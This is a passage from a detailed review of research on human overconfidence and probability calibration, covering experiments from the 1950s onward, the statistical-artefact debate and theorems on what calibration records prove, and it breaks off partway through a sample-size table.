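Interval questions produced much larger errors. The best-known evidence comes from a rough draft that Alpert and Raiffa circulated in 1969. They asked students at Harvard Business School, who knew the basics of decision analysis, for ranges that would contain unknown quantities, such as the proportion of students who preferred bourbon to Scotch. They described the ends of the range differently to four groups:

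| Ends of the range | Should miss | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of being lower, 1% of being higher | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% chance of being lower, 0.1% of being higher | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" | No set figure | 38% |

The students' ranges missed the true value about as often whether they were supposed to miss it one time in 50 or one time in 500. Ranges that should have contained half of the true values were also too narrow. In two later groups, they contained only a third before training.

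Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded from this and later studies that between 20% and 50% of true values typically fall outside ranges meant to miss 2%. Telling people to check their work did not always help. Hession and McCarthy (1974) urged 37 graduate students to make sure that their middle ranges captured half of the probability. Most narrowed the ranges in response, and their 98% ranges then missed the true value 47% of the time.

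People also made this error when they had relevant information. In 1973 T. A. Brown asked 31 people 14 questions, such as what the US consumer price index would be in December 1970, and gave them the past figures. The true value still fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. For 11 of the questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value.

The size of the error depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1975) found that when people chose the ends of their own 98% ranges, 34% of true values fell outside. When people instead gave the probability that a quantity exceeded each of several stated values, only 5% fell outside. Each group had just seven to nine people. Pitz (1974) also found that 44 students did worse when they chose their own ranges. Weather forecasters in Denver had shown the opposite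 pattern, and Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain the contradiction.

Knowledge seems to matter for ranges as it does for questions with two answers. Pitz asked participants for ranges with a one-third chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained the true value for 23% of the populations of countries, 27% of the heights of well-known buildings and 47% of the ages of famous people. Pitz presumed that participants knew most about the famous people, and the ranges for their ages were too wide.

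Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed that people start from their best guess and move too little from it in either direction, which makes the range too narrow. If a researcher supplies a value and asks for a probability, people may start from 50% instead, and moving too little from there would make them underconfident. Tversky and Kahneman reported data that fitted both predictions, but Pitz found overconfidence when he supplied the value, so their account cannot explain every result.

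A large US government study of reactor safety in the 1970s used ranges of this kind for the failure rates of components, with 5% of the probability beyond each end. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that if people had made these ranges too narrow at several stages of the analysis, the errors would compound instead of cancelling out.

### Training with feedback

Adams and Adams showed in 1958 that feedback could improve calibration. Their participants judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and 14 of them saw their calibration curves after each of five sessions. The gap between confidence and hit rate shrank by an average of 48% in this group, and grew by 36% in a group of six who saw only a tally of their answers. In a later experiment, eight people received feedback on judging coloured dots, general statements and lifted weights. They were then better calibrated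 on word pairs than eight who had received no feedback.

In Oskamp's study, teaching undergraduates how to do the task improved their calibration at least as much as giving them feedback on their calibration. He taught one group a few simple rules for reading the profiles, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. He gave the others feedback on their calibration, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%. The average gap between confidence and hit rate shrank from 17 to 10 points in the first group and from 15 to 11 in the second.

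*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reported the most intensive programme. Participants gave 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues took the sudden improvement to mean that people had learned to make simple adjustments to their numbers.

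Fifteen of the trainees also took the 500-question test described above, between three months and a year after their training. They got 67% right with an average confidence of 65%, so they had kept the habit of giving lower numbers. But as the questions got easier, their confidence rose only 30% as much as their accuracy, which was no better than untrained people did. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested the trainees might simply have been lucky to get a test about as hard as the ones they had trained on.

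The same test included eight people who had done research on calibration, among them Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. All eight were underconfident, apparently because they were determined to avoid the usual overconfidence. They got 75% of the answers right, with an average confidence of 68%. Their confidence rose 60% as much as their accuracy, which was better than in either of the other groups. The Perceptronics report, however, describes their calibration curves as just as flat as those of untrained people.

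Training also made people's ranges wider, but they were still too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa showed three groups their results and urged them to spread out their extreme values. In two groups, the share of true values outside the 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%, and in the third it fell from 21% to 9%.

### Reasons for being wrong

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people look for evidence in favour of the answer they have chosen and neglect evidence against it. In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the usual way. They then answered ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each of the two answers. The results were:

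| | Usual way | Listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Most of the fall in overconfidence came from the extra right answers, but that gain was small enough to be due to chance. The fall in confidence was less likely to be due to chance, but alone it would have reduced overconfidence by only 2.3 points.

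A second experiment tested the effects of supporting and opposing reasons separately. People chose an answer, wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it or one of each, and then gave their confidence. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people already think of one. Writing an opposing reason improved calibration modestly, with overconfidence falling from 7.4 to 5.2 points. People found it difficult to write opposing reasons, and Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 participants who wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The improvement in calibration remained statistically significant when they included these participants.

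Asking people for one reason for and one against their answer did not reliably improve calibration, although this too made them think of a reason against it. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the opposing reasons often only qualified the supporting ones. They repeated the task with 44 new people, who listed a reason for each possible answer before choosing one, and calibration still did not improve. The Perceptronics report mentions a later experiment in which giving reasons for and against also did not help. The technique therefore seems to work only if people search seriously for evidence that they are wrong.

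### The reviews of 1976 and 1982

In a 1976 review, Lichtenstein and colleagues drew three firm conclusions. People do not distinguish well enough between what they know and what they don't, so their calibration depends on how hard the questions are. Their most common error is overconfidence, and training can reduce it somewhat. The reviewers also complained that most of this research had little psychological theory behind it.

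The same three researchers updated their review in 1982, and Fischhoff published a companion review of attempts to correct the errors. The Perceptronics report summarises both. In a typical study, the share of correct answers rises only from 50% to 80% as stated confidence rises from 50% to 100%. Giving people personal feedback and asking them for reasons against their chosen answer had helped, but higher stakes, clearer instructions and simple warnings had not.

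The reviewers also admitted weaknesses in the evidence. Most studies pooled people's answers, so deceptive questions like the one about potatoes could distort the results. Using many questions reduces this risk. For their 500-question test, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked their secretaries to choose questions from almanacs and avoid deceptive ones, though this still relied on the secretaries' judgement. Pooling also hid people who were already well calibrated. They made up about a third of the trainees before training, but only six of the 71 people in the 1981 study.

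Studying individuals' calibration requires far more answers than most studies collected. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a test of 100 questions, the chance that she would appear perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half. A trainer who relied on such a short test could easily tell her that she had nothing to correct, or tell her to correct the wrong error.

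The choice of questions also affected how much overconfidence the experiments found. People are most overconfident on questions of moderate to great difficulty, and researchers mostly used these because they were less interested in people's confidence about easy ones. Critics later argued that much of the overconfidence in these experiments was an artefact of the choice of questions and of the statistics.

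## The dispute over whether overconfidence is a statistical artefact, 1980s to 2000s

Most experimenters who studied overconfidence chose the questions themselves and grouped the answers by stated confidence before calculating how many were right. The attempts to correct overconfidence that Fischhoff reviewed in 1982 did not change either practice. In the 1990s, critics argued that either one could make a sensible person look overconfident.

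### Questions drawn at random

Rome is farther north than New York, but almost everyone gets this wrong because New York has much colder winters. A quiz writer is tempted to include this pair and leave out Berlin and Rome, which nobody would get wrong. Suppose a woman has a rule of thumb that is right for 80% of all pairs of cities, and she says she is 80% sure whenever she uses it. She is calibrated for cities in general. On a quiz with many pairs like New York and Rome, her rule might be right only 60% of the time, and she would look overconfident by 20 percentage points.

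In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed that people who can't recall an answer look for a cue, and that their confidence matches how often the cue is right in the world they know. For example, when only one of two West German cities had a team in the top football league, that city was the larger one in 91% of cases. A student who has absorbed this, when asked which city is larger, picks the one with the team and says she is about 90% sure. If she finds no cue, she guesses and says 50%.

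To test the theory, they needed questions that nobody had picked for being interesting. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had argued for this kind of sampling decades earlier. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a 1944 study in which he tested a woman's perception on ordinary objects, instead of shapes prepared in a laboratory, by having her interrupted during her day and asked what she was looking at.

Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

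| | General-knowledge questions | Random pairs of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Right when 100% confident | 72.4% | 90.8% |

Average overconfidence disappeared on the random pairs. In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a new sample of 21 cities, it was 2.8 points on the cities and 15.4 points on the general-knowledge questions. Sixty of the students were overconfident about the cities, and 92 about general knowledge.

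In 1994, Peter Juslin, a psychologist at Uppsala University, also found almost no average overconfidence on randomly sampled questions. He attributed the earlier results to experimenters choosing questions informally from almanacs. This criticism applies even to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 500-question test, because they tried to avoid deceptive questions, which is not the same as sampling at random.

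The theory also explains an odd result from Ronis and Yates's 1987 study. Their participants were right more often on general-knowledge questions than on predictions of basketball games, yet were more overconfident about general knowledge, the reverse of the hard-easy effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues pointed out that a researcher can pick facts for their surprising answers but can't do the same with games that nobody has played yet. If they are right, overconfidence on a quiz may be a poor guide to overconfidence in forecasts.

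After every 50 questions, they also asked the students to estimate how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, the average estimate was only about one answer too low, although the students were overconfident about individual answers. On the city questions, they underestimated their total by about nine. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that overconfidence about single answers does not violate probability theory, since there is a long tradition of applying probability only to frequencies.

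That defence does little to help people who have to act on the answers, because they have no way of knowing that "100%" means something less. In the second experiment, the researchers told the students that 70% of their "70%" answers should be right. Even so, 67 of the students later estimated that some of their "100%" answers were wrong. Most explained that they had been certain of each answer at the time, but knew that a few would turn out wrong and couldn't tell which.

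### Strength and weight of evidence

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, offered a simpler explanation for the German results. The students had got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect could account for the whole difference in overconfidence. In one of their own checks, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city questions that had proved exactly as hard as the 50 general-knowledge questions, and the overconfidence came back. They took this as proof that selection mattered and the subject did not, but one would expect the same result if difficulty were the cause.

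Griffin and Tversky then asked people to compare pairs of US states. Participants got 68% right on population, 51% on voting rates and 49% on levels of education, according to Juslin, Winman and Olsson's *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000). Participants' average confidence was higher than their accuracy, even though nobody had picked the states to mislead them.

Griffin and Tversky based their explanation on a distinction between the strength of evidence and its weight. Strength is how far the evidence points in one direction, and weight is how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is the warmth of the praise and the weight is the credibility of the writer. In *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force on this work, Tversky (1990) proposes that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight. This would make them overconfident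 when strong evidence has little weight, and underconfident when weak evidence has a lot of weight.

An example shows how large the effect could be. One bag contains 60% red chips and 40% white, and another contains the reverse. A researcher tosses a coin to pick a bag and draws chips from it, putting each one back. If she draws three chips and all are red, the odds that she has the mostly red bag are (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. The probability is the same if she draws 17 chips and ten are red, because only the surplus of red over white matters and it is three in both cases. But three out of three looks far more convincing than ten out of 17. After 100 draws with 60 reds, the probability is above 99.9%, although 60% red looks unremarkable.

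Experiments with problems of this kind supported the proposal. People gave probabilities that were too high when a small sample had an extreme proportion, and too low when a large sample had a moderate one. In another experiment, people played a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They predicted their own choices and those of someone they had just met. They were clearly overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves. Tversky interpreted this to mean that a brief meeting can leave a strong impression based on very little evidence, while people have plenty of evidence about themselves.

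Unlike Gigerenzer's theory, this account covers tasks with no trick questions, but it is harder to apply to a quiz. Tversky admitted that outside the laboratory, evidence often cannot be separated into strength and weight. Someone might have a vivid but nearly worthless impression that one state is better educated than another, but a researcher can usually establish that it is worthless only by counting the wrong answers.

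### Noise in the reports

The German students were still miscalibrated under random sampling. They were right more often than they expected when their confidence was low and less often when it was high, and the two errors cancelled out in the average.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error can produce such a curve. They began with a contradiction between two bodies of research. People's answers were usually too cautious in experiments where researchers could calculate the correct probability, as with the chips, but usually too extreme in calibration studies.

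Suppose a judge answers many questions. Her chance of being right is 0.6 on half of them and 0.8 on the other half. She senses these chances correctly, but each probability she reports is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal odds.

| Probability reported | Share of answers | True chance of being right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.6 for half, 0.8 for half | 70% |
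| 0.9 | 25% | 0.8 | 80% |

The forecaster is right only 80% of the time when she says 0.9, and 60% of the time when she says 0.5. Her calibration curve is half as steep as the diagonal, yet she has no overall tendency to report too high or too low, since her average report is 0.7 and 70% of her answers are right. Her reports of 0.9 are too high by 0.1 because grouping her answers by stated probability puts all her highest overestimates together.

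If a researcher knew the true chances and sorted answers by those instead, the errors would average out over most of the scale. Answers with a 60% chance of being right, for example, would have an average report of 60%. Near the ends of the scale, this sorting makes people look underconfident. The report for an answer that is certain to be right can be too low but not too high, so any error pulls the average below 100%. The same noisy judge can therefore look underconfident when researchers sort answers by true chance and overconfident when they sort by reported chance.

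There is good evidence that reports are noisy enough for this to matter. Juslin and colleagues pooled almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory and fitted a model in which people's underlying judgements are accurate and only their reports contain error. With random errors that had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, the model typically came within about three points of the data. That is a close fit for a model with one adjustable number, but it doesn't prove that the underlying judgements are accurate, because nobody can observe them directly.

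Two of the researchers behind the noise explanation later looked for overconfidence that noise could not explain. In 1997 Budescu, Wallsten and Au published a method for testing whether judgements contained a systematic bias beyond random error. Juslin and colleagues list their study among several that found overconfidence on hard questions and that other psychologists took as proof that overconfidence was real. The noise explanation was in any case meant to explain only part of the observed error, since showing that noise can bend a calibration curve does not rule out other causes.

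In a 2000 critique of Erev and colleagues, Lyle Brenner asked whether observed overconfidence should be dismissed as a statistical artefact. There are good reasons not to dismiss it. The judge in the example has no bias, but a patient who hears "90%" from her still faces a 20% chance that she is wrong. Noise is also a fault in a judge, though not the bias that psychologists thought they had found. The distinction matters most to someone trying to correct the error, because averaging several independent reports on the same question would remove much of the noise but would not correct a judge who always says 0.1 too much.

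### The hard-easy effect re-examined

Griffin and Tversky's objection relied on the hard-easy effect as an established fact. Juslin and colleagues replied that noise and researchers' methods of measuring the effect produced much of it.

One problem is that the half-range scale runs only from 50% to 100%, so random error at either end can go in only one direction. Someone who is guessing should say 50%, and any error makes her answer too high, while someone who knows every answer should say 100%, and any error makes hers too low. Random error therefore creates overconfidence on very hard tests and underconfidence on very easy ones. Juslin and colleagues calculated from the size of the errors in their data that random error alone would produce six points of overconfidence when half of the answers were right, and six points of underconfidence when all of them were.

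The other problem is that researchers used the same hit rate to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Imagine four groups of people who all have an average confidence of 75% and who would get 75% right in the long run. On a short test, luck gives two groups 80% and two groups 70%. The groups with 70% seem to have had a harder test and to be overconfident by five points, while the other two seem to have had an easier test and to be underconfident by five points. The results show a hard-easy effect even though none of the groups is biased. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 test had avoided this problem and still showed the effect, but it did not address the problem at the ends of the scale.

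Joshua Klayman and colleagues (1999) avoided the second problem by splitting each set of questions in two. They used one part to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence, so that a lucky score in one part could not affect the other. With this method, they found no significant hard-easy effect across eight topics.

Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 sets of data from their own laboratory, all with randomly sampled questions:

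| Data | Change in overconfidence for each 10-point fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +6.3 points |
| Corrected for the ends of the scale | +4.1 points |
| Difficulty measured on separate questions | +4.2 points |
| Both corrections | +2.0 points |

The last figure is small enough to be due to chance, but its margin of error is 2.7 points either way, so the data are also compatible with a moderate effect of more than four points. Juslin and colleagues warned that mistakes in the two corrections might add up. Their results show that the raw data greatly exaggerate the hard-easy effect, but do not rule out a smaller real effect. Researchers looking for the effect in language models need to make the same checks.

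Their paper mainly reviewed 130 data sets on half-range general-knowledge questions. They counted a set as random only if the original researchers stated explicitly that they had defined a natural group, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn from it at random.

| | Chosen questions (95 sets) | Random questions (35 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Answers right | 64% | 72% |
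| Average overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average gap, ignoring direction | 10 points | 3 points |

People were equally confident on both kinds of questions, as Gigerenzer's theory predicts, but the number they got right differed between the two. Overconfidence on the random questions was 1 point, with a margin of error of 2 points, so it could have been zero.

To address Griffin and Tversky's point that random questions are easier, Juslin and colleagues compared question sets that were equally hard, with 65% of answers right in both groups. Overconfidence was 10 points on 29 chosen sets and 5 points on 12 random ones. Difficulty cannot explain this gap, so the choice of questions mattered too. But random sampling did not remove overconfidence on hard questions. The remaining 5 points might reflect noise or a real bias.

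Juslin and colleagues required a real bias to appear at most levels of difficulty, which is a demanding test. They found no study with randomly selected questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident. Griffin and Tversky's evidence came entirely from harder questions, and the same reasoning could "prove" that people are underconfident if a study used only easy ones. However, noise pushes results towards underconfidence on easy questions, so it could hide a small overconfidence bias there. About half of the random question sets that Juslin and colleagues reviewed came from their own laboratory, although they found similar results in sets from elsewhere.

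Klayman and colleagues took a middle position. They agreed that there was little overconfidence on questions with two possible answers, but they found much more when they asked people to give ranges. They still found some overconfidence overall, and it varied with the subject of the questions and the person answering.

### Why narrow ranges were harder to explain away

The Harvard students' 98% ranges, which missed the true value 46% of the time, were much harder for the critics to explain than the average gap of nine points on chosen questions. If the true values followed a bell curve around the students' best guesses, the ranges were less than a third as wide as they should have been.

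Noise can account for some overprecision. Suppose someone's 90% ranges have the right width on average, but each end is half a standard deviation too far out half the time and half a standard deviation too close in the rest of the time. The wide ranges contain the true value 97% of the time and the narrow ones 75%, so the overall figure is 86% instead of 90%. Narrowing a range lowers the figure more than widening it by the same amount raises it, because true values are more common near the middle. Errors in the best guess lower the figure further. In 1999 Juslin and two colleagues attributed most of the difference in overconfidence between ranges and other kinds of questions to noise. They also found a modest tendency for people to stay too close to their first guess, as Tversky and Kahneman had proposed.

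Overprecision also appears to be more persistent than other forms of overconfidence. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates it from overestimation (thinking you did better than you did) and overplacement (wrongly thinking you did better than others). On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. Half-range questions mix overprecision with overestimation, because people who are too sure of their answers also overestimate how many they will get right.

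Moore and Healy separate overestimation from overprecision by asking people about their score on a whole test. If people are at least 90% sure that they scored below five on a ten-question quiz, but 20% of them scored above five, they were too certain of their scores. People can make this error even if their guesses are correct on average.

*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* reports evidence that does not depend on asking people for ranges. The experimenters had people estimate an uncertain quantity when the penalty was larger for guessing too high than for guessing too low, or the other way round. The less sure people are of the answer, the further they should shift their estimates towards the side with the smaller penalty. The participants shifted their estimates less than their actual knowledge justified, as if they knew more than they did. Overprecision therefore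 can't be only a difficulty with writing down the two ends of a range.

### One curve, one set of questions

The noisy judge from the earlier example also shows how much a calibration curve depends on the questions. Suppose a researcher gives her only questions on which her chance of being right is 0.6. Her reports of 0.7 are then right 60% of the time, and she seems overconfident at that level. If he gives her only questions on which her chance is 0.8, her reports of 0.7 are right 80% of the time, and she seems underconfident. She judges the same way on both tests, with errors of the same size, and on each test her average report equals her hit rate.

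A calibration curve therefore describes a person together with a set of questions. Correcting this judge's 0.7 to 0.6 after the first test will make her calibration worse on the second. Whether a correction carries over depends on how the researcher chose the original questions and whether the new ones resemble them.

A flat slope alone does not reveal a bias, because noise also flattens the curve. Comparing average confidence with the overall hit rate is more informative for half-range questions, as long as the test is neither very hard nor very easy. It works less well for the full-range probabilities that forecasters usually give. If an event has an even chance of happening and a forecaster says 40% or 60% at random, she is 60% confident either way in half-range terms but will be right half the time, so noise alone looks exactly like overconfidence. Asking her about the same event again,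 after she has forgotten her first answer, would help to distinguish the two. Her answers will often differ if the cause is noise, but will be much the same if she exaggerates.

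## What a good calibration record can prove, in statistical theory since 1982

Statisticians found that good calibration proves much less than most people had assumed, even under ideal conditions with endless forecasts, prompt feedback and a forecaster who never reasons inconsistently. Later work dealt with real records, which are short enough for luck to make a good forecaster's calibration curve look worse or a bad one's look better.

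### A forecaster who must expect to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, sees whether it rains, and repeats this every day forever. He assumed that she is coherent, meaning that her probabilities obey the laws of probability and nobody can offer her a set of bets that she thinks fair but is sure to lose. He also assumed that she is a Bayesian, meaning that she uses the same laws to update her probabilities as evidence comes in.

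Dawid's theorem covers any endless series of days picked by a rule that does not depend on the outcomes of the days it picks. He proved that the forecaster must believe with probability 1 that the share of rainy days in the series will approach her average forecast for those days. If the rule picks the days on which she says about 30%, this is ordinary calibration. The rule could also pick Mondays, or days after rain.

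The proof treats each forecast as a fair bet. When a forecaster says 30%, she thinks she has a 30% chance of being too low by 0.7 and a 70% chance of being too high by 0.3, so her expected error is zero. Earlier errors can't help her predict the next one, because she has already used everything she knows in making the forecast. Over a long series of fair bets with limited stakes, the average gain or loss shrinks to zero.

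Suppose that each day she names a temperature and gives tomorrow's high a 50% chance of exceeding it, and that over several years the high exceeds it 80% of the time. Anyone else would conclude that her temperatures are too low. She, however, has to attribute the record to chance and cannot use it to forecast tomorrow's high. She also cannot recalibrate without contradicting herself. If rain has followed only 20% of her 30% forecasts, she cannot start saying 20% instead, because she already knew that record when she arrived at 30%.

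Dawid thought that no realistic forecaster would be so sure of her own calibration. He also accepted Cromwell's rule, that people should not give a probability of zero to anything that might happen, including long-run miscalibration. He concluded that forecasters should test their own beliefs as they would a statistical system, and change them when they fail. He admitted that this was incoherent and might not improve their forecasts.

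Joseph Kadane, a statistician who commented on the paper, accepted the theorem but did not find it troubling. He pointed out that coherence is a weak requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. The theorem also requires the forecaster to have worked out in advance how every possible discovery would change her forecasts, which no person could do. Unlike Dawid's ideal forecaster, real people make mistakes in working out what they believe, and a bad record can reveal such mistakes to them.

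The theorem shows that a forecaster's confidence that she is calibrated is not evidence that she is. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that two coherent forecasters can disagree about the weather while each is certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

### Ranking forecasters who are all calibrated

A forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated, so statisticians needed another way to distinguish better forecasters. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, ranked calibrated forecasters by what they called refinement. The three invented forecasters below are all perfectly calibrated in a place where it rains on half of all days.

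| Forecaster | Forecasts | Right if she must pick rain or dry | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% on half of days, 80% on the rest | 80% | 0.16 |
| Beth | 35% on half of days, 65% on the rest | 65% | 0.23 |
| Cleo | 0% on a quarter, 50% on half, 100% on a quarter | 75% | 0.125 |

Someone who knew only Ada's forecasts could produce a record just like Beth's. When Ada says 80%, he chooses at random, saying 65% three times out of four and 35% the fourth time. When she says 20%, he says 35% three times out of four and 65% the fourth time. It rains on 65% of the days when he says 65%. Since anyone can turn Ada's forecasts into Beth's by adding noise, nobody has a reason to prefer Beth's. In DeGroot and Fienberg's terms, Ada is more refined than Beth. The least refined forecaster always gives the base rate, and the most refined is always certain and right.

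Ada and Cleo can't be ranked in this way, because neither one's forecasts can be turned into the other's. Cleo has the better Brier score, but a commuter who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, and minds getting wet as much as carrying it needlessly, does better with Ada. A builder who pours concrete only if the chance of rain is below 5% can use Cleo's forecasts but never Ada's.

This problem does not affect calibration itself. Foster and Hart (2026) proved in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other proper scoring rule with a limit on its penalties, which excludes the logarithmic score. They also proved that rankings by refinement can change from one rule to another. Calibration under all these rules means that no one who acts on the forecasts at face value could have done better in the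 long run by consistently reading "70%" as some other number.

DeGroot and Fienberg noted that averaging calibrated forecasters can destroy calibration. If one forecaster is always certain and right, and another always says 50%, their average is 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. The average is badly underconfident, because it always rains after a 75% forecast and never after a 25% forecast.

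### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Dawid had wondered whether any coherent set of beliefs could be calibrated no matter what happened. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. He imagined weather that responds to the forecaster, so that the true chance of rain always differs from the probability she gives. In a simple version, it rains every time she says less than 50% and never when she says 50% or more, so her forecasts cannot match how often it rains.

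The forecaster can defeat such weather by choosing partly at random. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about what causes them. The weather may depend on all her past forecasts, but not on today's random draw. In a later review, Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof of a slightly weaker version:

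1. Allow the forecaster only certain probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and fix the number of days.
2. Treat forecasting as a game in which Nature chooses the weather, the forecaster chooses a method, and her loss is the calibration term of her Brier score.
3. Suppose Nature had to announce its method first, including any element of chance. The forecaster could calculate the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest value allowed. Over enough days, she would be nearly calibrated.
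4. In a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, the minimax theorem of game theory says that moving first is no disadvantage to a player who can randomise. Since the forecaster has a good reply to every method Nature could announce, she must also have a single randomised method that works against all of them.

This proves that a method exists without showing what it is, but later researchers found simple ones. Suppose it has rained on five more of a forecaster's 60% days than her forecasts implied, and on five fewer of her 70% days. Today she tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 70%. If it rains, a forecast of 60% increases the 60% error by 0.4, while a forecast of 70% reduces the 70% error by 0.3. If it stays dry, a forecast of 60% reduces the 60% error by 0.6, while a forecast of 70% increases the 70% error by 0.7. In either case, her total error grows by an average of only 0.05,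 and it would grow even less if the two forecasts were closer together. She can always find two neighbouring values like these, or one value with no error, because it can't rain less often than forecast on 0% days or more often than forecast on 100% days.

Ignorant forecasters can pass stricter tests too. Foster and Vohra describe weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. It fails on days that follow two dry ones, because those days are always wet. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out. Sandroni then extended the result to tests that have nothing to do with calibration. If a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and someone who knows the true probabilities would almost always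 pass it, then someone who knows nothing can pass it too, even if the choice of test is kept secret.

Few real forecasters are likely to have earned their records in this way, and the guarantee takes effect slowly. For forecasts in steps of ten points, the short proof needs far more than 1,000 days. But the theorem means that calibration alone can't prove that someone knows anything about the weather. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend testing experts by their Brier scores. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, nobody can expect to score below 0.25 in the long run. If it follows a pattern, only forecasters who have found the pattern can do much better than that. Sandroni's theorem covers only tests of a single forecaster, so it does not rule out comparing two forecasters on the same days.

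Foster and Hart also found the kind of guarantee Dawid had lacked. Their method replaces each forecast with the share of rainy days among earlier days with the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days when the forecaster said 70%, her next 70% becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers her Brier score by at least her calibration term, whatever the weather does and even if her errors change over time. The method keeps her way of sorting the days, so it also keeps whatever she knows about them.

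### Why rewarding calibration distorts forecasts

Seidenfeld's main objection was that a calibration score gives forecasters a reason to hide what they know. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that the chance of rain is 30% on 50 days and 70% on another 50. If she states those probabilities, her expected calibration error will average about 0.052 through luck alone. If she says 50% every day, it will average about 0.037, because luck evens out more in one group of 100 days than in two groups of 50. She gets a better calibration score by giving less useful forecasts, but her Brier score, a proper scoring rule, would worsen from 0.21 to 0.25.

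A forecaster can also use new forecasts to make up for past miscalibration. Suppose she has said 70% nine times, six of those events happened, and she is now 95% sure of a tenth. If she says 70% again and the event happens, her record at 70% becomes exactly seven out of ten. Dawid thought such tricks had limits, because they would not guarantee calibration on other selections of days.

Padding a record with easy statements works the same way on a larger scale. Suppose a forecaster was right on 40 of the 50 occasions when she said 90%. She then gives 90% to 50 statements she knows to be true, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. She has now been right on 90 of 100, which is perfect calibration. If she had given the easy statements 100% instead, her expected calibration error would have risen from 0 to 0.05, but her Brier score would have improved from 0.09 to 0.085.

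That comparison is fair only because it covers the same 100 statements. The padded record also looks much better on the Brier score than her first 50 statements alone, which scored 0.17. Someone who suspects padding can group the statements by subject or difficulty and check each group separately. Here that would show 40 out of 50 in one group and 50 out of 50 in the other. A record can also be padded by accident, when a list of questions mixes a few hard ones with many whose answers are obvious.

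### How many forecasts are enough

Even an honest record must be long to prove much. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes n independent forecasts at 90%, the standard error of her hit rate, or how far luck typically moves it, is √(0.9 × 0.1/n). For 50 forecasts that is 0.042, so her hit rate will usually fall between about 82% and 98%. She would get 40 or fewer right about one time in 40. A result that low is some evidence of overconfidence at 90%, but weaker evidence if someone chose that category because it was the worst of ten.

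Smaller errors take much longer to detect. Suppose that we want at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster, in either direction, and an 80% chance of catching one whose true hit rate is r when she says p. The number of independent forecasts needed is roughly

n = [(1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(r(1 − r))) / (p − r)]²

The last column below shows how many questions she would need if they came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes in the same group.

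| Stated probability | True hit rate | Independent forecasts | Related forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 315 | 950 |
| 50% | 55% | 780 | 2,350 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 | 2,940 |

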